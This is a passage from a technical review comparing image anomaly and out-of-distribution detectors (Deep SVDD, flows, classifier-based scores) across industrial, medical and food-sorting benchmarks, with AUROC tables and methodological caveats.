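| Maximum softmax probability | – | 0.962 | 0.869 | 0.896 |
| Nearest neighbours | – | 0.975 | 0.905 | 0.928 |

The classifier-based detectors in OpenOOD could not run on MVTec AD, so the benchmark cannot show whether Deep SVDD would find defects better than they do. It also has no normalising flows among its 35 methods.

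### One normal class or several

Yang and colleagues trained Deep SVDD on all ten CIFAR-10 classes as a single set. To map aeroplanes and frogs to the same point, the network has to discard the features that distinguish them, and those same features may be needed to detect an unfamiliar animal or vehicle.

Deep SVDD may perform much worse when the ID data contain several classes instead of one. On handwritten digits, its AUROC averaged 0.95 when Ruff and colleagues trained it on one digit at a time, but it was 0.558 in OpenOOD with six digits as ID data. Both tests used small convolutional networks, and in both the anomalies were digits absent from the training data.

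The number of classes may not explain the whole drop. With all ten digits as ID data, Deep SVDD had an AUROC of 0.550 on far-OOD images such as textures and landscapes, many of which can be distinguished from white digits on black by average brightness alone. A network close to hypersphere collapse would produce a similar AUROC. Yang and colleagues used common training settings for all methods that needed training, to avoid over-tuning, and did not repeat runs with different random seeds, so a failed run could have gone unnoticed.

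### A small flaw or a new object

DRÆM's results separate the effect of the type of anomaly from that of the number of normal classes. It scored 0.970 on defects but 0.577 on unseen digits, where familiar pen strokes form an unfamiliar digit. With all ten digits as ID data and textures and photographs as OOD data, it scored 0.991, so having several normal classes was no obstacle when the OOD images looked different in every detail.

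CutPaste shows the same contrast, scoring 0.912 on defects and 0.465 on unseen digits. Its training task teaches it to detect breaks in texture and outline like those a scratch makes, and a neatly written 7 has no such breaks.

### Two scores for Deep SVDD on MVTec AD

Yi and Yoon list an AUROC of 0.592 for Deep SVDD on MVTec AD, compared with OpenOOD's 0.908. Both figures are for defects in one product category at a time, so the number of normal classes and the kind of anomaly cannot explain the gap.

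The most plausible cause of the gap is the network used for Deep SVDD, though neither paper tests this. OpenOOD's description of its settings lists a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 but no network for MVTec AD. If Deep SVDD started from a large pretrained network there, it could detect flaws that a small network trained only on flawless products would miss. Better features also accounted for most of the improvement from Deep SVDD to Patch SVDD.

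### Healthy and diseased tissue

One medical benchmark, *BMAD* (Bao, Sun and colleagues, 2023), includes both families. It compares fifteen detectors on six image datasets from five medical fields. The detectors trained only on healthy images and had to flag diseased ones, much as in factory inspection. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of AUROC over five training runs.

| Images | Deep SVDD | CFLOW-AD | CS-Flow | Best of the fifteen |
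|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain, MRI | 0.870 ± 0.007 | 0.748 ± 0.053 | 0.909 ± 0.008 | PatchCore, 0.917 |
| Liver, CT | 0.540 ± 0.018 | 0.508 ± 0.045 | 0.594 ± 0.005 | SimpleNet, 0.723 |
| Retina, set with swelling | 0.742 ± 0.013 | 0.750 ± 0.058 | 0.873 ± 0.006 | PatchCore, 0.916 |
| Retina, set with three diseases | 0.768 ± 0.014 | 0.854 ± 0.021 | 0.985 ± 0.003 | PatchCore, 0.986 |
| Chest, X-ray | 0.645 ± 0.032 | 0.715 ± 0.015 | 0.832 ± 0.005 | CS-Flow, 0.832 |
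| Lymph nodes, microscope | 0.610 ± 0.018 | 0.557 ± 0.020 | 0.684 ± 0.004 | MKD, 0.775 |

Deep SVDD is clearly better than CFLOW-AD on brain scans and clearly worse on chest X-rays, so a study of either organ alone could have concluded that one family was better. Averaged over the six sets, the two flows differ more from each other than CFLOW-AD does from Deep SVDD, with AUROCs of 0.81 for CS-Flow, 0.69 for CFLOW-AD and 0.70 for Deep SVDD. PatchCore also averages 0.81, as does MKD, which trains a small network to imitate a pretrained one on healthy images and scores each image by how much the two networks differ on it. Both flows work on features, so the table provides no evidence about flows trained on pixels.

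The low scores on liver scans may arise because the healthy training scans come from one public collection and all the test scans, healthy and diseased, come from another. A detector that responds to the change of collection would flag the healthy test scans as OOD too. That would be correct under the definitions of OOD detection, but it would lower the detector's AUROC for disease.

Bao and colleagues kept most methods at the settings in the original papers and warn that these may be far from the best for medical images. They also used validation images that included disease to choose which checkpoint of each model to keep, which a hospital with only healthy scans could not do.

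### Wrong images, badly taken images and new diseases

Cao, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *A Benchmark of Medical Out of Distribution Detection*, divided the inputs that a diagnostic classifier should reject into three use cases:

- The image has nothing to do with the task, such as a photograph of a shoe or an X-ray of a hand sent to a chest classifier.
- The image shows the right part of the body but someone prepared it incorrectly, for example by taking it from the side instead of the front.
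- The image is correct but shows a condition missing from the training data.

They tested detectors on frontal and side-view chest X-rays, photographs of the retina and microscope images of lymph nodes, though the lymph-node test included no new diseases. Many methods worked for the first two use cases on X-rays and retinal photographs. For new diseases on chest X-rays, no method was significantly more accurate than guessing across repeated trials. The classifiers had been trained on ten chest conditions, and the detectors had to detect four others, including an enlarged heart and a collapsed lung. New diagnoses were also the hardest kind of shift for the feature flow that Lotfi and colleagues tested on brain scans in 2025.

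On average, the best method was a simple binary classifier that used the task classifier's features to separate ID from OOD images. The leading classifier-based methods beat every separately trained model except on retinal photographs. This result does not settle which family is better, because the separately trained models did not include a flow or Deep SVDD. They reconstructed images or compared their encoded features with those of other images. The comparison was also uneven, because the task classifiers started from ImageNet weights, while the ordinary autoencoders started from random weights and received images reduced to 64 by 64 pixels.

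The winning binary classifier also needs OOD examples. For the first use case, Cao and colleagues trained it on three randomly chosen OOD datasets and tested it on others. They report that their ranking was almost the opposite of the one Shafaei's group published in 2018 for everyday photographs, although the two studies shared code for the methods both tested. Berger, Paschali and colleagues (2021) likewise found that success on a benchmark of everyday images did not carry over directly to disease classification on chest X-rays.

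### Two large benchmarks without either family

OpenMIBOOD and ICONIC-444 are much larger, but both test only post-hoc detectors, which work with a finished task classifier. Neither includes Deep SVDD or a flow, whether trained on pixels or on features. Gutbrod and colleagues partly justify this restriction by citing OpenOOD's finding that post-hoc methods do no worse than methods that need training. But that finding mainly concerned different ways of training the classifier, and OpenOOD included no flows.

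OpenMIBOOD uses three classifiers. One recognises dividing cells in microscope images of tumours, another recognises instruments in videos of gallbladder surgery, and the third distinguishes Alzheimer's disease from normal ageing on brain MRI. ICONIC-444 uses classifiers of almonds, wheat varieties, kernels and food in general. The table compares average near-OOD AUROC values from these benchmarks with OpenOOD's values for CIFAR-10. Because the benchmarks define near-OOD differently, the ranking within a column is more meaningful than the differences between columns.

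| Detector | OpenMIBOOD | ICONIC-444 | OpenOOD, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis, several layers | 0.961 | – | – |
| GRAM | – | 0.881 | 0.586 |
| ViM | 0.807 | 0.855 | 0.880 |
| Mahalanobis, last hidden layer | 0.786 | 0.823 | 0.665 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.716 | 0.843 | 0.905 |
| OpenMax | 0.571 | 0.865 | 0.858 |
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.532 | 0.799 | 0.869 |
| RankFeat | 0.573 | 0.505 | – |
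| DICE | 0.445 | 0.779 | 0.811 |

On medical images, the Mahalanobis score computed over several layers ranks first, and DICE, which removes the less important weights from the classifier's last layer, ranks last. On industrial images, GRAM ranks first. It checks whether features in several layers occur together in the usual way. RankFeat, which removes the strongest component of the features before scoring, ranks last. GRAM's lead would have been hard to predict from CIFAR-10, where its AUROC of 0.586 is almost as low as Deep SVDD's. The ranking among classifier-based detectors changes between benchmarks about as much as their ranking against separately trained detectors.

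Both research groups found that feature-based detectors do better than confidence-based ones on their images, while the reverse tends to be true on ImageNet. They suggest that less varied images produce tidier feature spaces, in which distance is more informative. Gutbrod and colleagues measured an average standard deviation in pixel brightness of about 0.15 for their microscope and surgery images, compared with 0.23 for ImageNet. The link between image variety and detector performance is a correlation across a few collections that differ in many other ways, and Gutbrod and colleagues leave the cause to future research.

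Confidence was a poor signal of unfamiliarity in the surgery videos. The classifier's probability averaged 79% when it labelled a familiar instrument as a "grasper", but 94% when it gave that label to unfamiliar robotic instruments. Confidence-based detectors had an average AUROC of 0.34 on the robotic instruments, so they tended to rank these as more familiar than the known ones.

The task classifier's features also miss some anomalies. Even the leading method struggled to detect light smoke in the surgery videos, probably because the smoke often drifted through parts of the image without an instrument, where encoding it would do little to help the classifier's task. Deep SVDD and pixel flows are trained without instrument labels, so light smoke would be a useful test for them, but OpenMIBOOD does not include such separately trained detectors.

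In food sorting, too, a detector with a high AUROC can still accept many OOD objects. Krumpl and colleagues consider it unacceptable to throw away 5% of good products, so they also set the threshold to accept 99% of ID images. At that setting, GRAM accepted 55% of near-OOD objects and 37% of far-OOD ones. Even at the usual 95% setting, its almond detector let through 58% of cigarette butts.

### Pixels, tuning and sample size

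Three further differences between studies can change a result without any change in the kind of detector.

Pretrained features corrected RealNVP's reversed ranking of house numbers, and two reconstruction methods in *BMAD* suggest that they also help methods other than flows. On the retinal set with three diseases, f-AnoGAN, which reconstructs the image itself, reached 0.734, while UTRAD, which reconstructs pretrained features, reached 0.968. The two methods also use different networks, so the features may not explain the whole gap. On liver scans f-AnoGAN was slightly ahead, so pretrained features do not help everywhere.

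Tuning can matter as much as the choice of method. On VisA, CFLOW-AD has an AUROC of 0.915 in the comparison published with PatchFlow but 0.825 in the untuned runs by Abu Zaid and colleagues. CFLOW-AD was unstable in the untuned runs, so run-to-run variation may explain part of the gap.

Some methods are also tuned on OOD examples. The leading Mahalanobis method in OpenMIBOOD learns its layer weights from validation images that include OOD ones. On the tumour images it reached 0.918, compared with 0.632 for the version that uses only the last hidden layer. Gutbrod and colleagues call its results potentially misleading. It separated tumours almost perfectly when the species, scanner and institution had changed along with the tumour type, but did much worse on another human tumour imaged with the same scanner at the same institution. Part of its lead therefore comes from detecting differences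 in how the images were made.

The smaller the sample, the less any of these differences mean. In the forty-detector study, which had 58 clean pills and 12 with red ink, the standard error was 0.09 at an AUROC of 0.75. ICONIC-444's almond task has 190,000 near-OOD images and about 2,700 ID test images, which would reduce the standard error to about 0.004. Setting a threshold that accepts 99% of good products also requires many good products, because 1% of 58 clean pills is less than one pill.

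### The objection that detectors answer the wrong question

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that a task classifier is the wrong starting point, an objection that better benchmarks would not resolve. Feature-based scores measure whether an image's features are far from those of the training images, and confidence-based scores measure whether the classifier is unsure which known label to choose. Neither measures whether the image comes from a different source.

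To show the problem with features, they trained a network to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks, which it did with 95% accuracy. They then used dogs as OOD images. The training task did not require the network to distinguish dogs from cats, and the features of the two overlapped almost completely. The Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 0.537.

A detector may fail to pick out the information it needs even when the features contain it. Li and colleagues used OOD images to select the most useful directions in the feature spaces of four ImageNet classifiers. This raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis score by more than ten points on average. But the best directions for one OOD collection made detection worse on others, so an operator could not choose them in advance.

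They also estimated the error that would remain with any feature-based method by training a linear classifier on both ID and OOD features. On a difficult set of new ImageNet classes, this estimate was still above 5% for the largest network they tested. It is only a rough guide to the limit, because a linear classifier can divide the feature space only with a flat boundary, while a detector that measures distance from a centre can use a curved one.

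A classifier's confidence is an unreliable sign of whether an image is out-of-distribution (OOD). The classifier can be unsure about an ordinary ImageNet photograph because it shows several objects, yet confident about a striped texture that belongs to none of its classes. Across 14 networks and three OOD collections, maximum softmax probability accepted an average of 66.5% of OOD images when the threshold was set to accept 95% of in-distribution images.

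Li and colleagues do not recommend generative models instead. They repeat the argument that detection requires a ratio of densities, and illustrate it with ID data from a normal distribution with mean 0 and OOD data from one with mean 2, both with variance 1. A density model centred correctly at 0 has an AUROC of

$$\Phi(\sqrt{2})^2 + \bigl(1-\Phi(\sqrt{2})\bigr)^2 \approx 0.86$$

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. If the centre of the model moves ever further to the left, its fit becomes arbitrarily bad, but its AUROC rises to Φ(√2) ≈ 0.92, because it then simply ranks larger values as less familiar. The advantage depends on knowing where the OOD data lie. If their mean were −2, the badly fitted model would fall to 0.08, while the correct one would stay at 0.86.

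Their experiments with real images gave similar results. When RealNVP models of different sizes were trained on CelebA faces, those with better likelihood on faces did not detect CIFAR-10 photographs more reliably, and the AUROC eventually fell as likelihood improved. On ResNet-50 features, making a Gaussian model fit worse steadily improved its detection of new classes. Ding and colleagues found the opposite with diffusion models on DINOv2 features, so the effect of a better fit depends on the features and the density model.

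Li and colleagues add that a density model may learn irrelevant distinctions. Suppose the ID data contain equal numbers of dogs and cats, but 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. Each dog breed is then 100 times rarer than each cat breed, and a model that learned these frequencies could rank every dog as less familiar than every cat, though both are ID.

A defender of classifier-based detectors can accept these examples and still argue that a detector without guarantees can be useful. ViM has an AUROC of 0.98 on near-OOD brain scans in OpenMIBOOD, and GRAM averages 0.96 across all kinds of OOD image in ICONIC-444. The lack of a guarantee also doesn't favour the other family, since the proof by Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath applies to practically any score computed from a single input. Deep SVDD is especially open to the objection about missing features, because its training rewards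 the network for discarding differences between images.

Li and colleagues concede that pretraining on many classes generally helps. On their set of new ImageNet classes, maximum softmax probability at the 95% setting accepted 83% of OOD images with a ResNet-18 and 56% with the largest DINOv2 network. Some gains of this kind may come from prior exposure to the test images, which are drawn from ImageNet-21K, a larger collection often used for pretraining. The case for pretraining is also much stronger for features than for confidence. The surgical classifier gave its most confident "grasper" labels to instruments absent from its training data.
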